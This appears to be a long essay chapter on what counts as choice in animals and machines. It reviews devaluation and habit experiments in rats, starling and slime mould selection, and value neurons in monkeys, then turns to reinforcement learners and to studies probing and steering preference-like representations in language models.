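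In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson defend two criteria they proposed in 1990. They hold that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief about what it causes and a desire for that result, and that the belief and desire combine rationally. Contingency degradation tests for the belief, and devaluation tests for the desire.

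The belief criterion excludes some behaviour that looks obviously purposeful. Wayne Hershberger built an apparatus in which a food bowl moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick ran towards it, and came closer if the chick ran away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still believe that running towards the bowl worked, because they got the food about 30 per cent of the time.

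Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a single pigeon. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, so it pecked at the signal. They then changed the rules so that any peck cancelled the food. Because the bird pecked every time, food stopped following the signal, and the bird lost interest and stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it started the bird pecking again.

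This seems a good reason to deny that the pecking depended on a belief about what pecking does, but it doesn't show that the pigeon has no such beliefs about its other actions. Heyes and Dickinson admit that an action can fail their tests because the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. But they think the greater danger is that people will find beliefs and desires everywhere, including in sunflowers that turn to the light. Evolution makes a lot of behaviour look rational in an animal's normal surroundings, so they want to see what the animal does when its actions no longer have their usual results.

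An animal can meet both of their criteria with only one lever and one food. The criteria are therefore slightly weaker than step 1, which also requires the outcome to rank above another.

### Tasting the food in a new state

Heyes and Dickinson's own example of a misleading failure is a rat trained to press for sucrose solution while hungry. When the rat is thirsty instead, its pressing changes only if it has already had the solution while thirsty, although one would expect a change either way.

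Balleine found the same with hunger in 1992. According to *Animal emotion*, he trained well-fed rats to press a lever for either high-protein pellets or a sugary solution, both new to them. He then made some of the rats hungry and tested them with no food available. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had eaten one of the new foods while hungry, before the test, changed their pressing to match its new value. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues report the reverse case in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Rats that had learned to press while hungry did not press less when they were less hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

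These experiments count against two explanations of the two-lever example that don't involve a ranking of outcomes. The first is that a drive directly strengthens the push towards whichever lever satisfies it. Hunger did not change the pressing at once, so this cannot be the full explanation. The second is that the rat stores a separate value for pressing in each bodily state. But the rats had only eaten the food in the new state, and had never pressed the lever for it in that state, so they seem to have stored a new value for the food and then used it at the lever.

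Some of a rat's behaviour works differently. Burton and Balleine (2022) explain in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that changes in hunger or thirst directly affect habits and responses to signals that food is coming. For example, if a thirsty rat learns to associate a signal with salty water, that signal can motivate it later when its body is short of sodium. The drive explanation may therefore be right about these responses but wrong about goal-directed pressing.

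A person who has only eaten porridge on a full stomach can work out that it will be more welcome after a day without food. The rat, which has to taste the food first, apparently can't work this out, or at least doesn't use the idea when it presses. It has values for outcomes, but it gets them from experience rather than by reasoning from what it needs.

Psychologists disagree about how far this applies to illness. Balleine and Dickinson found that one pairing of sucrose with illness did not reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted the sucrose again and found it unpleasant. Rescorla's rats pressed or pulled less without that second taste. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) suspected that the results differed because of how close each action was to the food. In the earlier experiments,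 a rat pressed the lever and then had to push a panel to reach the sucrose. The pushing declined straight away, even when the pressing didn't. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing or pulling was the last step.

To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to do two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, first for water and then, in a single session, for sucrose. Eight of the rats received an injection right after the sucrose session that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to affect how they felt about the sucrose. In a test the next day without sucrose, the rats injected right away did the second action less than the other rats, but did the first action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats were injected right away, and then some tasted the sucrose again while others tasted only water. The rats that tasted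 the sucrose again did the first action less than those that tasted only water.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that two kinds of value affect the rat's actions. Actions close to the food respond directly to the food's associations, as the pigeon's pecks did, while earlier actions depend on the value the rat has experienced. If so, the earlier step is a clearer case of ranking outcomes than the last step before eating. The rat quickly gives up the last step when the food is bad, but changes the earlier one only after it has learned what the food is now worth.

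### After long training

In 1982 Christopher Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500, then put them off the food. In the test, the rats with less training pressed less, but those with more training pressed as much as ever. An animal can therefore go on working for food it would refuse to eat. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and people.

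*Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that rats' sensitivity to the food's value seemed to grow with training. The rats earned food for a number of lever presses, whereas many experiments that produce habits reward the first press after some interval. If a rat gets a pellet for every tenth press, pressing 40 times a minute instead of 20 earns four pellets instead of two. If it can earn a pellet about every 30 seconds, it gets about two a minute at either speed. According to one theory, habits form when working harder no longer makes a noticeable difference to the reward.

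*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats ignored the food's loss of value after 2 or 8 sessions of training, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. Rats with 16 or more sessions also preferred the lever they had trained on to an unfamiliar one, whereas rats with less training did not reliably distinguish between the two. An animal can therefore fail the devaluation test either because it has not yet learned what its action produces or because it has practised the action so much that the outcome's value no longer affects what it does.

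In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) proposes that habit formation depends more on predictability than on practice alone. Rats that can press a lever at any time in a long session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. But when his group rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, and only about half of the tones brought a pellet, the rats' pressing was still sensitive to the food's value after about 1,054 rewarded presses, so it had not become a habit. The group then compared rats that earned at least one pellet in every tone with rats that earned pellets in half of them, matching the number of rewarded presses. Only the first group formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result is certain. However, when the signal to start was the lever itself sliding into the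 box, rats formed a habit in both conditions.

Habits also turned out to be easy to interrupt. In one experiment, rats with a well-established habit received an unexpected meal of a different food in their home cage just before the test. They then pressed less for the food that had made them ill, whereas rats without the surprise kept pressing. In another, rats learned to press with a little practice in one box, then practised for much longer in a second. They pressed from habit in the second box, but their pressing again depended on what the food was worth when Bouton's group moved them back to the first box or into a third.

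So the rats had not forgotten what the lever produced. Bouton argues that a habit suppresses this knowledge in the place where the habit formed, but does not erase it, although a recent model by Omar Perez and Dickinson assumes that the habit does erase it. He describes driving towards his laboratory one Sunday when he meant to go to the grocery store, and correcting himself once he noticed. If the habit of the woman who takes the turning for her office works like the rats', she may choose that turning on a day when roadworks surprise her, but not on an ordinary Monday. Whether a rat or a person chooses would then depend on the occasion, and it would be a mistake to ask without specifying one.

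Evidence from people is mixed. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues produced a habit in a simple laboratory task in 2009, but Sanne de Wit and colleagues later failed to do so in several experiments. Bouton suggests that something in those experiments may have turned a habit back into a goal-directed action. That is possible, but it will be hard to test until someone identifies what interrupted the habit, because any failure to find a habit could be explained the same way.

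### Is goal-directed control model-based?

Many researchers attribute goal-directed behaviour to a model-based system and habits to a model-free one, but Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that this match is at least incomplete. The match seems natural because the model-free rat in the two-lever example keeps pressing for bad food, as a rat with a habit does.

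Their main objection is that habits may involve no values at all. On an older view, an animal forms a habit just by repeating an action, whether or not the action pays. Miller and colleagues describe a system that does this alongside one that learns values. Suppose the strength of a habit, H, moves a tenth of the way towards 1 whenever the rat performs the action:

H ← H + 0.1(1 − H)

If a rat's strength for pressing left is 0.9, it rises to 0.91 after another press and 0.919 after a second, even if both presses produce food that disgusts the rat. In a model-free system, the stored value would fall with each of those presses. The standard devaluation test can't distinguish the two because it provides no food, and both systems make a rat press when there is none.

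The habit system needs another system to select actions before it can form a habit. In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the reward probabilities are swapped after 1,000 trials. The value-learning system soon favours B, but the habit system favours A until the agent has chosen B often enough to form a new habit.

Researchers can make a rat's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed by inactivating different brain areas. But studies of model-free and model-based learning have tended to find both in overlapping areas, mostly those that support goal-directed behaviour. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that both kinds of learning belong to a single goal-directed system, with habits outside it. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported a signal that would suit a separate habit system. In mice, dopamine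 activity in one part of the striatum, a brain region that helps to control movement, tracked how unexpected an action was rather than how good its result was.

This proposal may be right about habits, but calling model-free learning "goal-directed" does not make it choice in the sense of step 1, because a system with only stored values for actions still fails the devaluation test. If habits are value-free, the proposal does remove a possible rival, since an animal acting from habit does not even rank actions and so lacks preferences in both Spurrett's sense and Sterelny's.

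The match can also fail in the other direction, because a system can pass the devaluation test without looking ahead step by step. In 1993 Peter Dayan described a learner that stores which later situations each action tends to lead to, but not the steps in between. Suppose a lever opens a door to a room with food in it. If the food goes bad, this learner immediately lowers the value of the lever. If someone moves the food to another room, it has to press the lever and go through the door to learn that the lever is no longer useful. A fully model-based rat that had seen the food moved could work this out in advance. Dayan's learner still evaluates actions by the present value of their outcomes, so it may meet step 1 despite having a rather poor grasp of how its environment works.

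### Looking ahead at a fork

Rats sometimes stop at a fork in a maze and look one way and then the other before going on. In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman took this behaviour, called vicarious trial and error, as a sign that they were considering their options. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded activity in the hippocampus as rats did this. The hippocampus contains many place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers can estimate the rat's position from which cells are firing. While the rats paused, the estimated position moved ahead of them, down one path and then the other.

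This is some of the best evidence that an animal can represent options that are not in front of it. It also suggests that the rat might compare options by imagining going each way and seeing which result it prefers. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that all planning works this way, by simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. That conflicts with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that a person first forms an intention, which ends her deliberation about what to do, and then plans how to carry it out. If every simulation already includes the means, she decides on ends and means together.

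But a rat could represent a path without representing what is at the end of it, let alone ranking the outcomes. In 2009, Matthijs van der Meer and Redish found something closer to a representation of the outcome. Cells in the ventral striatum that responded when rats received a reward also became active at the point in the maze where the rats had to decide, before any reward arrived. The rats may have been evaluating an imagined outcome, though the activity might also reflect a general expectation that food was near.

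Later work makes the sweeps look less like deliberation. In 2020, Kenneth Kay and colleagues found that as a rat approaches a fork, its hippocampus can switch between representing the two possible paths about eight times a second, whether or not the rat stops to look. In 2025, Abraham Vollan and colleagues reported that such sweeps alternate between left and right even when a rat is running in an open space with nothing to decide. Some sweeps extended into places the rat had never visited and could not reach. The brain may therefore survey its surroundings constantly, which would look like a comparison of two options when the rat is at a fork. A rat could still use this survey to decide, but the sweeps alone don't show that it does.

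The hippocampus also replays paths while an animal is still, and this activity raises the same problem. In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported recordings of replay in rats that had to find which arm of a maze held a reward. The replays did not predict where a rat would go next. They more often featured places where the rat had found rewards before or places it had not visited for a while. This fits a role in storing memories better than a role in making plans.

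There is better evidence that rats can control which places they represent. In 2023 Chongxi Lai and colleagues put rats in a virtual arena and connected the display to their place cells. In one task, a rat moved to a goal by activating the cells for that place, without having to run there. In another, it stayed where it was and used the same method to move an object to a goal and keep it there. The rats learned to do both, and could hold the representation of a distant place for several seconds.

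This is a useful kind of stimulus independence, because the rat represents one place while it sees another. But the rat received a reward for representing the goal, and did so in order to bring something there, so the representation worked as a command. The woman with a free afternoon, by contrast, can think about a full pool and then decide to mow the lawn instead. To show something similar in rats, an experimenter would have to find a rat that represented a place and what it would get there, then rejected that place because another was better.

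### Starlings that don't compare

An animal may show an orderly preference between two options without comparing them. Alex Kacelnik and his colleagues at Oxford have studied how starlings select between coloured keys that deliver food after different delays. In the wild, a starling usually meets one item of food at a time and has to decide whether to take it or keep looking. Kacelnik's group suggested that the birds use the same process when they meet two items together.

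In their sequential choice model, each option on its own produces a response after some delay, which tends to be shorter for better options. If two options appear at once, both processes run independently and the bird takes whichever finishes first. Suppose a starling presented with a red key alone pecks it after 1, 2 or 4 seconds, with equal probability, and pecks a green key after 3, 5 or 6 seconds. When both are present, there are nine equally likely combinations:

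| | Green at 3 | Green at 5 | Green at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red at 1** | Red | Red | Red |
| **Red at 2** | Red | Red | Red |
| **Red at 4** | Green | Red | Red |

Nothing in the bird has registered that red is better than green, even though it takes red eight times out of nine and so appears to have a strong preference.

If a bird deliberates in the ordinary way, weighing two options against each other, choosing should take longer than accepting one option alone. In the model's race, choosing should take the same time or less, because slow responses tend to lose. In the example, the bird takes 4.67 seconds on average to peck green when green is presented alone, but always takes 3 seconds when it picks green over red. In a series of experiments, Kacelnik's group found that how quickly starlings accepted options alone predicted their preferences, and that having two options did not slow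 them down.

The race compares how quickly two responses develop, so it is a comparison in a sense, just as the robot with two errors compares them when the larger one steers its wheels. Each response may still depend on a represented outcome. A starling that had become averse to the food from the red key might peck that key more slowly and therefore take green more often, which would look exactly like Rescorla's result with the lever and the chain. The devaluation test can therefore show that outcomes matter to an animal without showing whether it ranks them against each other when it selects.

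### A slime mould that does

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single enormous cell with no nervous system. It spreads over its food and avoids light. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman had it select between food patches that differed in richness and lighting, such as a richer patch in the light and a poorer one in the dark. Its selections were transitive, so an observer could rank the patches consistently.

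But when Latty and Beekman added a third patch that was worse than the others, the slime mould's preference between the first two shifted. This violates the principle economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A diner who prefers soup to salad should not switch to salad because the restaurant also offers a bad sandwich, though people sometimes make this mistake. Latty and Beekman concluded that slime moulds value options by comparing them with the other available options.

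So a slime mould, which has no brain, seems to compare its options, while a starling may not. This makes it hard to recognise choice by signs of comparison in behaviour. The slime mould can probably compare patches without representing an outcome, such as food it has not reached, because the cell can spread towards several patches at once and respond to the food and light it meets. What happens in one part of the cell can affect the rest, so a new patch can change how it responds to the old ones. Sensitivity to the other options is therefore not enough for choice, and choice does not require it if the ranking is stable.

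### Neurons that track value

If animals rank outcomes on a common scale, researchers should be able to find that scale in the brain. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that they might have found it in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. The monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, then A is worth three times as much to it per drop. The monkey should choose one drop of A over two of B, but four drops of B over one of A.

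Some of the neurons Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded responded more strongly as the value of one of the offered juices rose. Others tracked the value of the offer the monkey took, whichever juice it was. Neither group's activity depended on which side of the screen showed the juice or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. This suggests that the neurons represent the value of a juice and not of a movement. In a second study, from 2008, they found that a neuron's response to a given juice did not change when a different juice was offered with it, unlike the slime mould's response to a food, which can change with the alternatives.

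A neuron's activity might vary with value without affecting what the monkey does. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues applied small electric currents to the area while monkeys considered their offers, and found that this could bias their choices. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* adapted the incentive learning experiments to mice that had gone longer without food than in training, and linked the same area to learning what a reward is worth in the new state.

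Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) question whether the brain contains values at all. They point out that economists infer value from choices, so it is hard to show that a neuron represents value rather than one of the many things that vary with it. A monkey offered more of its favourite juice will probably also pay more attention and be more excited. They suggest that animals may often learn directly what to do in each situation, without calculating what anything is worth. Researchers on human decisions have described many rules of thumb that work like this. For example, someone might buy whichever brand she recognises, and an economist could still describe her purchases with a scale of values.

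Their argument is strongest against the idea of a single scale that gives each option a definite amount of value. Step 1 requires only a ranking. A monkey could rank grape juice above apple juice, and apple juice above water, even if there were no fact about how many times better one is than another. The idea that animals learn directly what to do would be a greater threat to Step 1, since it involves neither a scale nor a ranking. But an animal that had learned only what to do should fail the devaluation test.

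In 2004 Alicia Izquierdo, Robin Suda and Elisabeth Murray tested monkeys this way. The monkeys learned which objects hid one food and which hid another. The researchers then let them eat as much as they wanted of one food and offered them pairs of objects, one for each food. Normal monkeys mostly chose the objects that hid the other food. Monkeys without an orbitofrontal cortex chose the food they had just eaten much more often than normal monkeys did.

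## Learning machines and language models

Researchers who study monkeys have to infer what an animal has stored from its behavior. The four steps should be easier to apply to a program that learns from rewards, because the engineer who wrote it knows whether it stores values for actions or a model of what leads to what. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to judge because their developers do not specify what any inner state will represent.

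### Learning to act for later rewards

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks which machines are agents. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an output is an action if the system has learned to produce it when in a certain inner state, and has learned this partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. On this theory, a bird that has learned to eat red pellets is acting when it pecks them. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because pecking then gets it food, that state comes to cause pecking.

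Butlin thinks Dretske's theory is too permissive because AlexNet also meets its conditions. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each training picture, a program compared the network's answer with the correct label and adjusted the network. The network came to have a pattern of activity that occurs when it is shown pictures of pandas and produces the answer "panda", as Dretske requires, but it doesn't pursue any goal.

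AlexNet's answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training would ignore such an effect anyway. Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. A move may earn nothing by itself but lead to a position where points are available. DQN learns the value of such moves from the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

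where R is the reward, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the move just made, Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best move in the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose opening a door earns nothing and taking the treasure behind it earns 10. Both values start at 0, there is no discount, and each update closes half of the error. On the first run, only taking the treasure gains value, rising to 5. On the second run, the error for opening the door is 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, so its value rises to 2.5.

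Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs for the sake of their consequences. On this view, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. A network that learned by copying DQN's moves would not be an agent, even if it played identically. A planning program whose programmer supplied its model would not be an agent either, because it has learned nothing.

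Whether a system is an agent on this account does not settle whether it chooses. DQN is an agent, but it stores only action values, so it fails step 1 for the same reason as the model-free rat. The planning program is not an agent, but it could still compare outcomes it represents and act on the result. The four steps concern what happens inside a system when it selects, regardless of how it came to work that way.

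### Searching ahead with a model

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin makes a stronger claim about systems that use a model to search ahead. He thinks they are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. One such system is R-Max, a 2002 algorithm that he describes in the earlier paper. It keeps one table of the expected next states for each action and another of the expected reward in each state. To select an action, it works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards for each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

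Suppose a robot that works like this is standing in a hall with two doors, and looks two rooms ahead:

| Door | Next room | Room after that | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | Kitchen (2) | Garden (1) | 3 |
| **Right** | Corridor (0) | Workshop (5) | 5 |

The robot goes right. Later, someone carries it to the workshop, where it now receives a reward of only 1, and it corrects the workshop's entry in its table. Back in the hall, the right door is worth 1 and the left door is still worth 3, so the robot goes left on its first try and passes the same test as the model-based rat.

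The robot ranks sequences of rooms by their predicted reward, as a person who cared only about pleasure would rank options by the pleasure they expected from each. This answers a possible objection that the robot ranks only amounts of reward and uses the rooms just to calculate them.

The objection identifies a real difference between reward and utility. The robot's number for the workshop is a forecast of the reward signal it will get there, so it can be wrong. When the robot changes that number from 5 to 1, it corrects a mistake. The woman who values a full pool at 8 isn't forecasting anything, so she could later value it at 1 without having been mistaken before.

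Whether looking ahead involves ranking outcomes also depends on what the model contains. Another robot might store only the total reward it expects from each pair of moves, such as "right, then straight on", with no record of the rooms. It would look just as far ahead, but after its trip to the workshop it would have no entry to correct, so it would go right again.

The first robot also does fairly well on steps 3 and 4. It can use its entry for the workshop from any room, and during the search it represents being there without believing that it is there or setting off. It stores what leads to what separately from how good each state is, which is enough to rank familiar outcomes, but it can't work out the value of a room it has never visited. The four steps are only necessary conditions, so doing fairly well on them doesn't prove that the robot chooses, but they give little reason to deny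 that it does.

### World models without a ranking

R-Max has a model because its designers gave it tables to fill in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probabilities of moving between states do not change and that there are at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n stages, such as reaching the engineer and then raising the alarm, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 80 per cent as often as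 a perfect agent would.

Given the agent's responses to enough goals, an observer can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals with 51 stages, the error is at most 0.1. For goals with 5,001 stages, it is at most 0.01. An agent half as successful as a perfect one needs goals with 101 stages to guarantee the 0.1 limit.

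The proof gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two ways. Suppose a lever opens a door with a probability that the observer doesn't know. The agent can press a red button and succeed if ten pulls of the lever open the door at most 6 times, or press a green button and succeed if they open it more than 6 times. It presses green, but when the observer raises the threshold from 6 to 7, it presses red. A perfect agent would make these choices if the probability were 0.7, because the chance of more than 6 openings would be about 0.65 and the chance of more than 7 would be about 0.38. So the observer can infer that the probability is near 0.7.

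This is a much stronger result than Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators, which Richens and colleagues criticise because a regulator could satisfy it by doing the same thing in every state. Their own theorem does not cover agents that only pursue goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent need not have learned anything about the probabilities, and no observer could recover them from its behaviour. In their experiments, the theorem's assumptions were stricter than necessary. They trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and could recover a fairly accurate model even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents it describes as less general, and to environments that agents can only partly observe.

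In this framework, somebody else supplies the goals, so an agent can have a world model without ranking outcomes by preference. A taxi driver who can reach any address must know the city, but we can't tell from that knowledge where she would go on her day off. The agent with the buttons compares how likely two outcomes are, not how good they are.

The theorem doesn't even establish that the agent represents outcomes in the sense of step 2. It is about the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation, so it would apply equally to a giant table that lists a response for each situation. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

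### Utilities for language models

A language model learns to predict a text's next token, which may be a word or part of one. Butlin argued in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. But developers usually train language models further to be helpful assistants, sometimes by reinforcement learning, and his argument doesn't rule out agency in those models.

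Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences in 23 language models, including GPT-4o. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then presented the outcomes in pairs and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. To these answers they fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

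P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In a cycle, a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The largest models did this less than 1 per cent of the time. Random answers would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns for three outcomes are cycles.

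These results show that the models select consistently, which is all that revealed preference theory requires. Other results suggest more than consistent selection. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible outcomes, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, they valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at roughly the average for the individual candidates. This would be hard to do by storing a separate answer for every description.

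Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple formulas, called probes, to predict the utility of an outcome from the activity it produced inside a model. The probes predicted utility quite well, and did better in larger models. But the researchers did not change the activity to see whether the model's answers changed, so the probes don't show that the activity causes the answers.

Another possible explanation for all of this is that a language model has learned how an assistant of a certain kind would rank outcomes. A novelist can similarly say which of two jobs her character would take, and answer hundreds of such questions consistently, without wanting either job. The model would then represent a ranking, but the ranking might not influence what the model does when it isn't answering questions about preferences.

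Answering "A" also doesn't bring the parrot. As with Hausman's voter, the answers can still be called preferences. But step 1 concerns selecting an option because of its outcome, and the questionnaire tests only how the model ranks outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether such rankings carry over into behaviour and reports a gap between the two. It also mentions research from the same year in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did their tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found that in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, but this result also concerns only what the models write.

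Other researchers take account of beliefs when they fit preferences to decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then look for the costs that would best justify the decision. This deals with the problem that Ramsey faced, but the costs still summarize selections. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits utilities to outcomes and derives the values of actions from them, but it assumes a utility function, so a good fit would not show that the language model contains one.

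### Changes of wording and role

A language model's answer can depend on details unrelated to the outcomes, such as the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. Suppose a model picks the parrot 90 per cent of the time when it is option A, but only 30 per cent of the time when it is option B. The combined figure is 60 per cent, which looks like a mild preference for the parrot, but the order had a much larger effect. A model that always answered "A" would look perfectly indifferent. Combining the answers is a reasonable way to measure a preference despite the order, but it hides how much the preference affects each selection.

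Sometimes there are no outcomes to rank. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies how models respond when asked for a number between 1 and 30. Models give some numbers more often than others, and the study uses "preference" to mean the way a model distributes probability among equally valid answers in a given context. This preference ranks outputs, and nothing suggests that the model expects one number to lead to a better outcome than another.

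The role a model adopts can affect its preferences even more than the wording does. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), the same model had quite different preferences as a helpful assistant and as an "evil" character, with a slight negative correlation between its utilities in the two roles (−0.146).

A model can change its answer and still have a stable ranking. The job-seeker changed her mind when she learned what one of the jobs paid, and a model that reverses its answer after learning something similar may be ranking outcomes well. A change is suspicious when it follows from the order of the options or a slight rewording, since neither gives any information about the outcomes. A change that follows from giving the model a new role is harder to classify, because the role doesn't alter what the outcomes are like but may alter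 which ranking the model uses.

### Looking for values inside the model

At each layer, a language model's activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. In a method called steering, they test whether a direction in that space matters by shifting the activity along it while the model runs and seeing what changes.

Gilg and colleagues used probes and steering to study preference. They repeatedly had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between two tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing fiction. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000, and the researchers used the choices to fit a utility to each one. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

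A probe might predict a model's choices by detecting what each task is about. If a model usually prefers maths to fiction, for example, a probe that recognised maths would predict many of its choices without measuring how the model evaluates the tasks. *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the work, raises this worry. Gilg and colleagues tested it by comparing harmful and harmless versions of the same requests. The probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower when Gemma was a helpful assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it was playing the evil character. A similar probe on a separate program that encodes what a text is about scored the harmful versions lower in both cases. So the original probe seems to track an evaluation that depends on the role.

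Steering provided evidence that this evaluation affects what Gemma does. When Gilg and colleagues pushed the activity for one task up along the probe's direction and the activity for the other task down, the probability that Gemma picked the first task rose to about 0.99. It fell to about 0.01 when they reversed the pushes. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

This is much better evidence of an inner ranking than a questionnaire, because the states that the ranking compares also help to cause the selection. But Gemma ranks tasks, and it may prefer writing a poem to solving an equation without representing what either would lead to. If so, it ranks actions, as the model-free rat does. Telling Gemma that it adores cheese raised the scores of tasks about cheese, but that changes its tastes, not its information about outcomes.

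A closer parallel to the devaluation test would keep the tasks and the role the same and change only the consequences of one task. Suppose Gemma usually picks a crossword over an essay, then learns from an unrelated document that finishing the crossword will delete someone's photographs. If it immediately switched to the essay, and using steering to cancel the change in the crossword's score prevented the switch, this would be good evidence that it ranks the outcomes it represents.

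Steering results also call for caution more generally. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in 59 of the 60 combinations it examined, the direction that best detected truth or sentiment was not the best one for changing a model's behaviour. Gilg and colleagues' results fit this, since their probe worked best at layer 32 and their steering at layer 23. *When Every Choice Is Correct* also points out that a successful intervention identifies a place where researchers can control a behaviour, but not how much of the model's ordinary behaviour that place explains.

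### Signals of how things are going

Some internal states that look like values may serve a different function. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had Qwen3-8B rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and told it only whether each attempt had succeeded. From this they identified a direction in the model's activity that correlates with being on the right track. Increasing activity along this direction during maths problems made the model less likely to stop and correct itself, while decreasing it made the model change course more often.

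But when Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in a list, the model did not pick it more often. They conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is. It therefore works more like the error in a feedback controller than like a ranking. A low value leads the model to try something else, which doesn't require comparing two outcomes.

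*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports something similar in models that learned to navigate a maze. Reinforcement used a state that existed before that training and that estimates how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, come closer to testing choice. They gave a model two meaningless "zones" and used steering to put it in a positive or negative state in one of them. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it preferred. Steering affected the model's preference partly by changing what it wrote about each zone, but they found that the hidden state alone was enough to influence the selection. Stronger steering had a larger effect.

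The model could be doing this in two ways. It might represent the state it would be in if it returned to each zone, and rank the zones by how good those states are. Or each zone might simply have acquired a value, as the left lever did for the model-free rat. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change how good one of the states was without involving the zones, and then offer the model the zones again.

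The effect was almost absent in a model without further training, and appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers. This is consistent with the maze study, since a state can exist in a network before it influences what the network selects. When a model could steer itself, it regularly removed a negative state but did not tend to create a positive one, which is also how a controller that only corrects deviations would behave.

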